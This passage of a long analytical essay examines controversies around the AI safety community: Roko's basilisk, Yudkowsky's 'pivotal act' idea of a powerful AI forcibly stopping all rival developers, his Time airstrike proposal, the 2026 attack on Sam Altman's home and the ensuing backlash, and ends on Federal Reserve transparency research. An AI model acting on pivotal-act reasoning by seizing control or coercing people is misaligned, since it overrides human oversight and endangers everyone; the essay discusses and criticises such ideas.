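Yudkowsky replied, "Listen to me very closely, you idiot." He told readers in capital letters not to think in detail about superintelligences that might blackmail them, because only that could give a superintelligence a motive to follow through. Roko had mentioned that someone at Yudkowsky's institute was having terrible nightmares about the idea. Yudkowsky deleted the post and its comments, and banned the subject for about five years.

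The ban made the idea famous. A few months later, an anonymous editor of RationalWiki, a site that debunks pseudoscience, wrote that LessWrong was deleting any post containing "this one evil idea", and added, "Yes they really do believe that." RationalWiki remained the main source on the affair for years because LessWrong members could not discuss it on their own site. Its editors thought Roko had been promoting Yudkowsky's project, when he had been arguing against it. In 2014, *Slate* called the basilisk "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time" and told readers that at least some LessWrong members held all the beliefs that made it dangerous.

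The wiki article criticizes these accounts for offering no evidence of such belief except the deletion itself. LessWrong is defending its own reputation here, and the inference was natural, since Yudkowsky had written that Roko's post "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things". He explained in 2014 that he had never thought Roko's version was right, but had worried that some variant might work and saw no reason to leave up an idea that could do nobody any good. His original comment is compatible with this, because in it he doubted that anyone knew enough to be blackmailed, but few outsiders would have noticed that doubt among the passages in capital letters. A LessWrong member remarked in *Today's xkcd* that Yudkowsky could hardly complain if people learned about the basilisk from RationalWiki after he had censored the discussion for years.

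At least one person took a similar idea seriously. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that Ziz LaSota, the central figure in a breakaway group that prosecutors have linked to several killings, had come to believe that unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world. Her belief differs from Roko's argument, but it is the sort of variant Yudkowsky said he feared.

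### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky originally used the word "pivotal" for any event that would make a large difference a billion years later, for better or worse. An AI that seized the universe would be pivotal, and so would a technique that made people vastly more intelligent. A cure for cancer would not, because it would leave the danger from AI unchanged. Researchers mostly needed a word for the good events. In November 2021, with Yudkowsky's agreement, a forum member rewrote the online definition so that a pivotal act had to make a large positive difference. Some older posts therefore use "pivotal" to describe the end of humanity.

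A pivotal act need not be violent under either definition, but Yudkowsky's usual example was "burn all GPUs", the chips that developers use to train AI. His *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists many reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would kill everyone. He argued that the chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so two years after one developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be too. In his view, a careful developer who builds only a weak, safe AI protects nobody, because a reckless rival will build a dangerous one months later. He concluded that somebody must use a powerful AI to stop all the other developers. He believed that any AI able to do this could also kill everyone, so its developers would have to control it properly at the first attempt.

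He used the example mainly to test other people's proposals. When someone suggested a way to make AI safe, he would ask whether it could control a system able to shut down every GPU in the world. He also wrote, "I don't actually advocate doing that", and explained that the microscopic machines needed to hunt down the chips would be needlessly hard to control. He said that all the pivotal acts he knew of were politically unacceptable, and that he had picked one he could honestly disown. Elsewhere on the forum he said that the easier act he had in mind was also unacceptable, but he didn't say what it was.

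A hostile reader can describe Yudkowsky as an influential man who has something drastic in mind, will not name it, and talks about a decoy so that he can deny supporting it. In his defence, he explained in public what he was doing and why. Nobody had an AI that could carry out either act, and his essay argued that an attempt would probably kill everyone. A journalist could accurately report that Yudkowsky thought something as drastic as burning all GPUs was necessary, but not that he planned to burn them.

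Tone is another difficulty. When the idea of firing a nuclear weapon at every chip factory on Earth came up on LessWrong, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't call it pivotal, because people would rebuild the factories within a generation and the danger would return. A regular reader would see an ordinary clarification of a technical term, but an outsider would more likely notice that he questioned the plan's usefulness without mentioning the deaths.

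The sharpest criticism of pivotal acts came from inside the community. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch wrote that he had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that the first lab to build a safe AGI should forcibly shut down all the others. More people joked about it, and he could not tell whether they meant it. For example, someone might say at an event that a lab should "just melt all the chip fabs", then deny wanting that.

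Critch argued that such an intention does harm long before anyone can act on it. Rival labs would hear of it, for instance from departing staff, and would race harder and take more risks because they feared for their property and even their physical safety. A lab with such a plan would also have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an enemy, and those people would soon start to suspect one another. If the lab did build a powerful AI, it would feel pressure to use it before its competitors could defend themselves.

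Critch also thought the reasoning was flawed, because a lab does not have to stop its rivals by itself. It can show influential outsiders what its AI can do and help them regulate the technology. He wanted humanity to develop ways of destroying dangerous hardware in an emergency, but he objected to AI labs planning it.

One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* answered that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan, and that people turn to pivotal acts because they expect governments to do nothing. Another objected in the LessWrong comments that Critch had not shown the problems he raised to be harder than getting all the major governments to agree. Critch replied that nobody could judge a pivotal act apart from the years of alarm that would precede it. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he then argued that the world could reach the same safe result by acceptable means, such as an "AI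 immune system". Yudkowsky did not agree that this example was politically acceptable either.

Critch's argument is a reason for labs not to have such plans, even secret ones. He believed the leading labs had none. But their employees can read LessWrong too, and an ambiguous joke there may frighten them as much as a real plan would.

### What the *Time* article proposed

In March 2023 more than a thousand people, including Elon Musk, signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky thought a pause was far too little. In a Time article published on 29 March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that governments should track every GPU sold and, if a country outside the agreement was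 building a large GPU cluster, "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike".

In its next paragraph, the article asked governments to make preventing extinction by AI "a priority above preventing a full nuclear exchange", and said that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

Press reports varied in quality, but few left these words out. Business Insider led with the call to "shut it all down". Futurism quoted the airstrike sentence almost exactly, but added that Yudkowsky wanted a shutdown "by any means necessary", which he had not written. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* said that he wanted to "threaten to nuke countries", but also quoted the relevant passages at length.

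Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), which he wrote after somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI's Sam Altman. He accused some accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, of inventing quotations in which he calls for "bombing" or "nuking" data centres.

| Version | Source | Difference from the article |
|---|---|---|
| "by any means necessary" | Futurism | The article listed particular measures |
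| "threaten to nuke countries" | Vice | The article accepted a risk of nuclear war but did not propose a nuclear threat |
| "bombing datacenters" | Opponents, according to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* | Leaves out the treaty, the governments enforcing it and the word "rogue" |
| "nuking datacenters" | Opponents, according to *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* | Replaces an ordinary airstrike with a nuclear one |

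"Nuking" is false. "Bombing" is harder to judge. An airstrike on a building is a bombing in ordinary English, so opponents who told Yudkowsky that he had "pretty much said that" were right about the strike itself. But "bombing" could equally describe an attack by a man with a truck bomb, which is the reading Yudkowsky most wanted to rule out. Putting it in quotation marks also attributes to him wording he did not use.

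Vice's headline reflects Yudkowsky's article more accurately than Vice's sentence about nuking countries does. Yudkowsky did rank extinction by AI as worse than nuclear war, and he believed that anyone who built a superintelligence under present conditions would cause that extinction. The headline leaves out this second belief. Many people would agree with the ranking but disagree about whether building advanced AI amounts to choosing extinction.

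### Is the willingness to risk war the real scandal?

Yudkowsky's main defence in 2026 was that force imposed by law is different from violence by individuals. People can learn the tax rules, pay what they owe and never face the police, and he wanted enforcement of a ban on superintelligence to be just as predictable and avoidable. He made the same point in a 2023 statement, reproduced in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, and credited George Orwell and Robert Heinlein with teaching him to admit that "politics rests on force".

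He also explained why he had mentioned airstrikes instead of leaving enforcement vague. He argued that a treaty nobody enforces is worthless, and that governments sometimes blunder into war because they misread a polite warning. He cited one account in which Hitler invaded Poland partly because he took Britain's diplomatic language for weakness. In Yudkowsky's example, North Korea, which has about 50 nuclear weapons, builds a secret data centre from stolen chips. The United States and China tell it to shut the site down or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but he would not let that risk prevent the strike.

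Critics can quote all of this accurately and still be appalled. Vice argued in 2023 that nuclear weapons already exist, while the AI that Yudkowsky fears does not, and that an American strike on a Chinese data centre, or a Chinese strike on an American one, would start a war "full stop". Some effective altruists agreed, including one who put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 20 per cent and called it insane to risk nuclear war on that basis. Others answered that even a 10 or 15 per cent chance of extinction would justify drastic measures.

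Whether a readiness to strike is justified depends on how much it would reduce the risk of extinction from AI, not on the total size of that risk. If, hypothetically, it made extinction 5 percentage points less likely and nuclear war 20 points more likely, it would be worthwhile only to someone who thought extinction more than four times as bad as nuclear war. Many people do think so, since extinction also rules out all future generations, but they would still need a reason to believe the policy would reduce the risk of extinction by that much. The *Time* article did not estimate the reduction.

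Vice assumed that America and China would be enemies bombing each other's data centres, while Yudkowsky's later example has them acting together against a small country. That would be much less dangerous. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007 without setting off a wider war, though neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons. But the *Time* article referred only to "a country outside the agreement", and readers in 2023 had good reason to think of China. Vice's alarm on this point was a fair response to what Yudkowsky had written, and it remains fair once the misquotations are corrected.

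### What the forum background added

Yudkowsky published the airstrike proposal in a magazine under his own name, so there was no gap between his private and public views for anyone to expose. A reporter soon raised the article at a White House press briefing. The forum archive instead gave readers material for judging him.

Vice described Yudkowsky's proposal as in keeping with his "previous claim to fame", "freaking out" over the thought experiment known as Roko's basilisk, and did not mention that he had rejected Roko's argument. The episode has no bearing on whether a treaty needs to be enforced with airstrikes, but readers asked to accept a risk of nuclear war may reasonably want to know how the writer has judged danger in the past. By his own account, Yudkowsky showed poor judgement in banning discussion of the basilisk.

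The posts on pivotal acts were more relevant, and Vice left them out. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky had written that "We can't just 'decide not to build AGI'", and that even if every powerful actor held back, this would only buy time unless progress in chips and software stopped everywhere. Less than a year later, he was asking governments to stop AGI development. Governments, rather than a developer with a powerful AI, would now use force against those who refused. This was much closer to Critch's position than to Yudkowsky's earlier one.

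A suspicious reader could say that Yudkowsky had kept the coercion and found a more respectable body to carry it out. The *Time* article supports a kinder explanation. He wrote there that, according to friends, people outside the industry who first heard of the danger from AI suggested not building it, and that this had given him "a tiny flash of hope". By 2026 he was saying that politicians had turned out more sensible than he had expected. Readers need the forum posts to weigh these explanations, so in this case the archive helps fair-minded readers as well as hostile ones.

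Discussion under Yudkowsky's essays also keeps producing comments that critics could quote. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* rejects attacks on AI companies chiefly because they would not work. Yudkowsky compares them to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, and says he will not dwell on the moral objection because some readers would find it unconvincing. This invites argument about whether violence works, and several LessWrong members responded by citing the American Revolution. One wrote that we should not even hope that sane people "will abstain from acting against people who seem to be trying to kill everyone". Another, who had reviewed the research on protest, was 80 per cent confident that violent protests don't work and 90 per cent confident that peaceful ones do. A critic who quoted only the first of these comments would be quoting accurately but would misrepresent both the thread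 and the essay.

### Nick Bostrom's old email

The controversy over Nick Bostrom concerned an archived message from 1996, before LessWrong existed. He was then a graduate student and belonged to the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped that technology would free people from ageing and other human limits. In a discussion of offensive language, he praised blunt statements and gave as an example the claim that black people are less intelligent than white people. He said he thought the claim was true, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. He later said he had apologised on the list within a day.

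By January 2023 Bostrom was directing the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* had brought the risks of AI to a wide audience. That month he published the email with a pre-emptive apology, in which he repudiated what he had written and called the slur repulsive. But he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in intelligence between racial groups, because he said this was not his field. His refusal drew almost as much anger as the email. He wrote the apology as a professor who knew who would read it, whereas he might have written the email as a student showing off to a mailing list that admired bluntness.

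Bostrom's email is not excused by the background that its new readers lacked, because the full message still contains a racist claim that he said he believed. Yudkowsky's sentence about airstrikes, however, is less alarming when read in the context of the treaty he proposed.

The email had nothing to do with AI, yet critics used it against AI safety and effective altruism as a whole, much as Goffman would have predicted. The Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's main organisations, publicly condemned Bostrom's words. Oxford opened an investigation, and Bostrom says it concluded that August that he was not a racist and that his apology was sincere. The university closed his institute in April 2024, but the university and the institute had disagreed over its administration for years, and Oxford had stopped it from hiring in 2020, before the email resurfaced.

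## How was the AI safety community blamed in 2026?

Earlier disputes about AI safety forums concerned what their members had written, but in 2026 opponents also blamed the community for what a reader did. After a man allegedly tried in April to firebomb the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, a White House adviser said that "doomers" had helped incite the attack. In September a researcher left Anthropic, another AI company, with a warning about human extinction. The warning drew more than 100 million views, and dozens of accounts on X then stepped up their attacks on people who shared his fears.

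### The attack on Sam Altman's home

*Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026) gives the FBI's account of 10 April. At about 3.37 a.m. Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, allegedly threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighbouring houses that Altman owns in San Francisco, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5 a.m. he struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair. Security staff reported that he said he had come to burn down the building and kill anyone inside. Nobody was hurt. The police who arrested him found incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene, a lighter and a three-part document.

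In the first part, headed "Your Last Warning", the writer said that he had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed the names and addresses of AI executives, board members and investors. He wrote that if he was going to "advocate for others to kill and commit crimes", he had to lead by example. In the second part, he discussed "our impending extinction" and the danger from AI. The third part was a letter to Altman in case Altman survived.

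Moreno-Gama faces federal charges over the firebomb and state charges that include attempted murder. He pleaded not guilty in state court in May. His public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (Rodríguez, 2026) reported that the court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for treatment instead of prosecution. Ward said the defence was not pursuing that option for now, and that Moreno-Gama had been suffering from acute psychosis. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, when prosecutors must show they have enough evidence for a trial.

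Psychosis would reduce his responsibility, but warnings about AI could still have played a part. The fears people have during a psychotic episode often come from ideas they had already encountered.

### What he had posted

PauseAI, a campaign group founded in the Netherlands in 2023, wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. According to its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence*, Moreno-Gama joined its public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. None explicitly called for violence, but moderators thought one was ambiguous and warned him. The group says he held no role, took part in no campaigns and attended no events.

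PauseAI banned him after the attack. A moderator then began deleting his messages, as the group usually does with banned users, but stopped when colleagues realised that investigators might need them. PauseAI disclosed the deletions itself, and they would have looked much worse if a journalist had found them first.

*Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) quotes a message from 3 December 2025: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." On a campaign's server, this could easily have been a call to join a protest, but after the attack it read like a threat.

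Garry's List, a website founded by the tech investor Garry Tan, reported that Moreno-Gama held six "community roles" within PauseAI and called himself "Butlerian Jihadist", after a fictional holy war against technology. This report and the group's denial may both be true, because a "role" on Discord is a tag attached to a member's name, and many servers let members choose their own.

He also tried another group, Stop AI, several months before the attack. Its two founders had once been involved in PauseAI, but Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American sister group, says she threw them out because they wanted to break the law in their protests. Stop AI says Moreno-Gama introduced himself on its public forum, asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?", and stopped posting there after receiving a firm yes.

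### The case against the doomers

*Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) collects several accusations that followed the attack. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said that doomers take a "very, very negative" view of people, connected the firebombing with that outlook, and warned that such ideas "do have consequences". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the attack "the logical outcome" of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In another post, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), Krishnan told the doomers to look at "what they have helped incite".

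Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, made a more careful case. She read Moreno-Gama's Discord posts and saw "a long radicalization process" shaped by talk of existential risk. She told Goldman that Elmore was "never advocating violence", but argued that young, anxious people looking for a purpose could turn to violence without anyone telling them to.

She could also point to an earlier case. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place after callers warned police that Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. Kirchner had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader and was still missing the following April. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* describes statements in which he justified almost anything he might do on the grounds that OpenAI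 would "kill everyone and every living thing on earth". We can't tell from two cases how often this belief contributes to violence, but they make it hard to maintain that it never does.

Defenders of the community replied that AI executives had spread the same fears. Gizmodo recalled them telling Congress how frightening the technology was. After the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified", as Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* reported. This weakens Lehane's standing to blame the community, but it doesn't answer Weiss-Blatt, because if frightening predictions can radicalise people, the executives share the responsibility with the community.

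A better reply is that anger about AI has other sources. Days before the firebombing, somebody shot at the home of Ron Gibson, an Indianapolis councillor who had backed a local data centre, and a note reading "No data centers" was found under his doormat. Princeton researchers counted at least six cases in a year of local officials being threatened or harassed over AI policy or data centres. jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* reports that most AI safety writers condemned the attack on Altman, but the reaction on Instagram was different. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that people who never read LessWrong also enjoy seeing a chief executive attacked.

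Wright distinguished blame from cause. In his view, people are not morally responsible for violence that their words provoke if they neither supported it nor meant to encourage it. But he thought it fair to argue that some kinds of speech make violence more likely, and that knowing which kinds would help conscientious people choose their words. He thought the impression that rich opponents of regulation stop safety arguments from getting a fair hearing might be just as important a cause. His example was OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who had donated $50 million to a political group that opposes AI rules. Wright admitted that all of this was speculation about one unbalanced man.

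### Does expecting extinction justify violence?

The attack could be the "logical outcome" of a belief that AI will cause extinction only if that belief were enough to justify it. To justify the attack, someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone must also believe that hurting Altman would make this less likely, that nothing less harmful would work as well, and that their own judgement is reliable enough to risk someone's life. The first of these beliefs conflicts with the AI safety community's own view that several companies are racing to build the same technology, since removing one executive would not stop the race. Most people who fear extinction have responded in other ways, such as campaigning for laws, joining an AI company to make its models safer, or resigning from one.

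The worse the predicted disaster, the smaller the chance of success a person needs before an extreme act seems worthwhile. Yudkowsky's main argument against violence after the attack was that it doesn't work. Relying on that argument alone is risky, because a frightened reader may decide that this time violence will work. PauseAI rejected violence regardless of whether it works, declaring that "Violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for."

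Agustín Covarrubias, co-director of Kairos, a nonprofit that encourages people to work on AI risk, told The Washington Post that it was wrong to blame the AI safety community for the attack. But he accepted part of the criticism, saying that people can misread arguments about such high stakes as a justification for extreme action, and that preventing this "needs to be an active, ongoing effort".

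### Is an open forum responsible for its readers?

PauseAI argued, correctly, that no organisation can predict or control everyone who joins a public server. Warnings are also much easier to see when reading 34 messages after an attack than when those messages are mixed in with thousands of others. But moderators control which posts they remove, whom they warn and whom they report. By PauseAI's account, its moderators noticed the one message that seemed doubtful and acted on it.

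The exchange on Stop AI's forum is more troubling, because a newcomer who asks whether he can talk about violence gives a clearer warning than one who says it is time to act. The firm answer kept violent talk off the forum, but it also meant the group heard nothing more from him. It is hard to say what else anyone could have done, since by Stop AI's account he had named no target and made no threat.

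PauseAI also claimed that peaceful movements make violence less likely, because without them frightened people would act alone, with nobody "urging restraint". Similarly, Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman that ignoring people's concerns can feed resentment and, at the margins, lead to extreme behaviour. This is plausible, but Moreno-Gama had a peaceful movement available to him for two years. He seems to have stayed on the edge of it, reading and occasionally posting, and many members of an open forum never do more than that.

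### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) recounts that Coxon resigned on 8 September, two months before he would have received his shares. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed within hours and put the chance of this happening within a decade above one in ten. More than two dozen members of Congress called for action. Elon Musk, who was building a rival AI company, called the affair a "psy-op", a campaign of psychological manipulation.

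Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described a panic among millions of people who had just discovered that AI researchers routinely calculate the odds of extinction. Researchers had published such estimates on open forums for years, so no leak was involved. Fortune (2026) suggested that earlier warnings had spread less because the public was not yet angry about AI. When the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, for example, ChatGPT was five months old and data centres were not a political issue. Coxon had chosen to speak publicly, but the colleagues whose beliefs he described had not, so in a sense he exposed them.

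A Chinese translation of Duncan's essay, 虎嗅网's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), also changed the date in Coxon's warning from the end of the decade to the end of the century.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Ben Goertzel (2026), who is trying to build AI with general, humanlike intelligence, disputed the story that Coxon's work as a programmer had alarmed him. Goertzel argued that Coxon had feared such systems long before he joined the companies, and that an effective altruist network had helped him stage his exit. He accepted that the fear was sincere. If Goertzel is right about the order of events, Coxon's warning is weaker evidence than it seemed, because readers might have assumed that something inside the laboratories had changed his mind. That order of events would not reduce the danger or undermine Hubinger's estimate.

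### Johnston's study of the backlash

Accusations of an organised scare campaign were not new. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported that President Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, was already blaming public dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" in November 2025. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) investigated who was making such accusations after Coxon's post.

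Tyler Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and identify dozens of accounts promoting the backlash. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some accounts called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left". Others criticised METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or argued that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. All nine lines of attack were long-standing, but the use of each rose sharply after Coxon resigned and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development.

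He found that much of the activity came from an overlapping group of accounts with links to the White House, the AI industry and its political organisations, including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the political fund Leading the Future. *The crypto playbook doesn't work for AI* (Piper, 2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz and Brockman financed the fund, which began with $100 million. The White House reposted a Pentagon account's statement that America wants "Americanism, not effective altruism". Around the same time, Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX".

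Johnston also found heavy posting by people with no known industry ties, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger". A few critics on the left, such as Jim Stewartson, dismissed the warnings as hype that serves the AI companies.

The study is good evidence that people with a financial or political interest joined in loudly, but much weaker evidence that they coordinated. Johnston selected accounts because they were promoting the backlash, so the sample can't show what share of all criticism came from the industry. A sudden rise in posts is to be expected after one gets 173 million views, and posts by safety campaigners very probably rose that week too. Shared drafts, payments or identical wording would be better evidence of coordination than timing. The study's categories also mix insults, such as calling someone a cultist, with policy arguments that need an answer, such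 as the claim that liability law is sufficient.

Johnston has a stake in the dispute. The Future of Life Institute's *Why OpenAI Is Trying to Silence Its Critics* (2025) introduces him as the head of the Midas Project, which applies the tactics of animal rights watchdogs to AI companies. OpenAI had subpoenaed both his organisation and Nathan Calvin of Encode. The institute that interviewed him is also PauseAI's largest single funder. Johnston chose the search terms and categories for his count, and someone from Leading the Future might have chosen others, though none of this makes the count wrong.

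He conceded that AI safety has wealthy backers too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that tech donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade on nonprofits and grants to make elite institutions take the risk seriously. One campaign group, ControlAI, got about 8,000 views for all the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, compared with 1.6 million for a single video it paid another creator to make.

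Money on either side is a reason to check a claim, though it doesn't make the claim false. But ten thousand hostile posts are poor evidence of public opinion if paid advocates wrote or promoted many of them, and so are millions of views bought by a campaign group.

### Critics outside the industry's campaign

Some of the most detailed criticism came from writers with no known tie to the AI industry's political groups. Duncan, a software engineer, argued that the loudest warnings about AI come from a 25-year-old subculture centred on LessWrong, whose members now staff AI companies, safety institutes and the charities that fund them. Duncan's essay describes a ceremony in Berkeley in December 2025 at which nearly 500 people contemplated the possible end of humanity, workshops that some former participants called coercive, and a breakaway sect whose members have been linked to six deaths. Duncan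 did not allege a conspiracy, and described the people involved as "not a secret society" but "a social scene" in which friendships, funding and love affairs overlap.

The ceremony and the love affairs tell us little about whether advanced AI is dangerous, but Duncan also makes a more serious argument about conflicts of interest. According to 虎嗅网's summary of the essay, AI evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to the same core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, and no rules require anyone to step aside. The remedies proposed in the summary are compulsory declarations of interest, independent replication of results and outside oversight. An evaluator who is friends with a model's developers can still measure its abilities correctly, but outsiders can't know this unless someone else repeats the measurement. Safety advocates who want governments to regulate AI companies ought to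 welcome this argument, since it also applies to the companies' own safety teams.

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), Faine Greenwood objected to the community's priorities. Greenwood imagined a country that ignored drones hitting airliners and paid young bloggers to study superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones at people. In Greenwood's view, money and attention similarly go to extinction while the public worries about jobs, data centres, scams and violence. The essay also brings up Roko's basilisk, sixteen years after it was posted, as though AI safety experts spent their time on it. A reader who first hears of the community through a joke about "time-manipulating basilisks" wouldn't know that most LessWrong members had rejected the idea.

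Greenwood's comparison with dogs growing thumbs assumes, without showing, that the larger danger is absurd. But AI systems had gained alarming new abilities that same year. Wright describes how Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it could find security holes in every major operating system and web browser. Greenwood's complaint about priorities doesn't depend on this comparison, though. A small, like-minded group may misjudge which harms matter most to other people, even if it is right about one of them.

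### Public opinion during the backlash

Concern about AI rose while the community was under attack. Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research which suggests that the importance the public places on AI grew more in one week of September than in the previous year. American voters were already wary in April, when Fortune (2026) reported an NBC News poll in which 26 per cent viewed AI positively and 46 per cent negatively.

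None of these figures measures trust in AI safety groups. According to the Inquirer, pessimism about AI in polls has usually been linked to more immediate concerns, such as automation and damage to human relationships. A voter who thinks AI has become more important may therefore agree with Greenwood, and may never have heard of PauseAI. Coxon's post set off both the rise in concern and much of the backlash, so the polling can't show whether concern would have risen further without the attacks.

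Effective altruism was little known before 2026. In 2022, Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed American adults and estimated that well under a tenth had heard of it and could say roughly what it was. Later that year, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, who had been one of the movement's largest donors, was later convicted of fraud. Rethink Priorities found that members were less satisfied with the movement after the collapse, but most other Americans had no opinion of it to change. When a White House account set "Americanism" against effective altruism in September 2026, many readers had probably never heard of the movement.

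Johnston thought the backlash was working "in many ways" and pointed to the politicians who had repeated its arguments. They included the president, who could block federal regulation however much concern the public expressed in polls.

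## Does fear of exposure make discussion worse?

When opponents publish one group's messages, other researchers learn that somebody may read theirs too. This could improve discussion if people check their facts before they speak, or make it worse if they keep doubts and half-formed ideas to themselves. Both seem to have happened at the US Federal Reserve, which offers the best evidence. The evidence about scientists and AI researchers is thinner, but several of them moved sensitive conversations out of sight, which looked bad once it became known.

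### The Federal Reserve's transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its 19 members meet in private eight times a year, and 12 of them vote at a time. From the 1970s, staff taped the meetings to help them write the minutes. They typed up nearly every word before reusing the tapes and filed the copies, but members believed that nobody kept a full record. Most members learned about the transcripts in October 1993, when Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve's chairman, Alan Greenspan, for more openness. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and in February 1995 it formally extended the policy to future meetings.

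Greenspan had warned Congress against this. He said members tested new ideas on each other and rejected many of them, and that worrying about publication would turn the record into "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". Researchers could test his warning because most members had not expected the change, and the transcripts show how they talked before and after it.

Official votes are a poor measure of disagreement, since members usually voted with Greenspan even when they had argued with him. Meade (2005) therefore read the transcripts of 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997 and recorded who spoke against his proposals. Members disagreed aloud about interest rates roughly 30 per cent of the time, but only 7.5 per cent of official votes were dissents.

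In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) used these records and found that members voiced less disagreement once they knew that outsiders would read their words. In an earlier working paper (2004), they reported the same result for opinions on the current interest rate and on the committee's "bias", its signal about where rates might go next. They explained it by members' concern for their careers. A member who is unsure of her judgement takes less risk by agreeing, because being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong with everyone else.

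This study compared the years before and after 1993, but the economy also changed over that period, and President Clinton appointed governors with more academic backgrounds.

### Better preparation and less argument

*Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2017) dealt with this problem by comparing members with one another. It covered the 19 people who were serving when the news broke, from four years before to four years after. Each meeting had two main discussions. Members first took turns describing the economy, largely from prepared remarks. Then Greenspan proposed a policy and the others responded, which called for more improvisation.

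In the policy discussion after 1993, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. This suggests that members were reading from scripts. But the Fed also began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short interruptions.

A newcomer has more to gain or lose from outsiders' opinions than somebody who has spent decades at the Fed, so if concern for reputation caused the changes, newcomers should have changed more. Hansen and colleagues estimated how much more a member changed than a colleague with 20 more years at the Fed. For example, the newcomer's use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by about four more per meeting than the veteran's, or roughly half the pre-1993 average of about eight. The table gives each result in this form.

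| Newcomers' extra change after 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers quoted | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Range of policy topics | no clear change | narrower |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, newcomers also raised topics that differed more from their colleagues'. They seem to have prepared more for the part of the meeting where they could, and then taken less part in the argument. Hansen and colleagues found no similar pattern when they reran the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990, which makes it less likely that newcomers' behavior was already shifting this way.

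The evidence on dissent is weaker than the evidence on questions. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent with a statistical model, based on Meade's records, of which topics members tended to raise when they disagreed with Greenspan. They found no clear change for the average member, and their result for newcomers became uncertain when they sorted the transcripts into 70 topics instead of 40. They also compared newcomers with veterans using Meade and Stasavage's own measure of dissent. Newcomers appeared to dissent less, but the difference could have been due to chance. Publication probably made newcomers more cautious, but it is less certain that the whole committee disagreed less.

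### Did the committee gain or lose?

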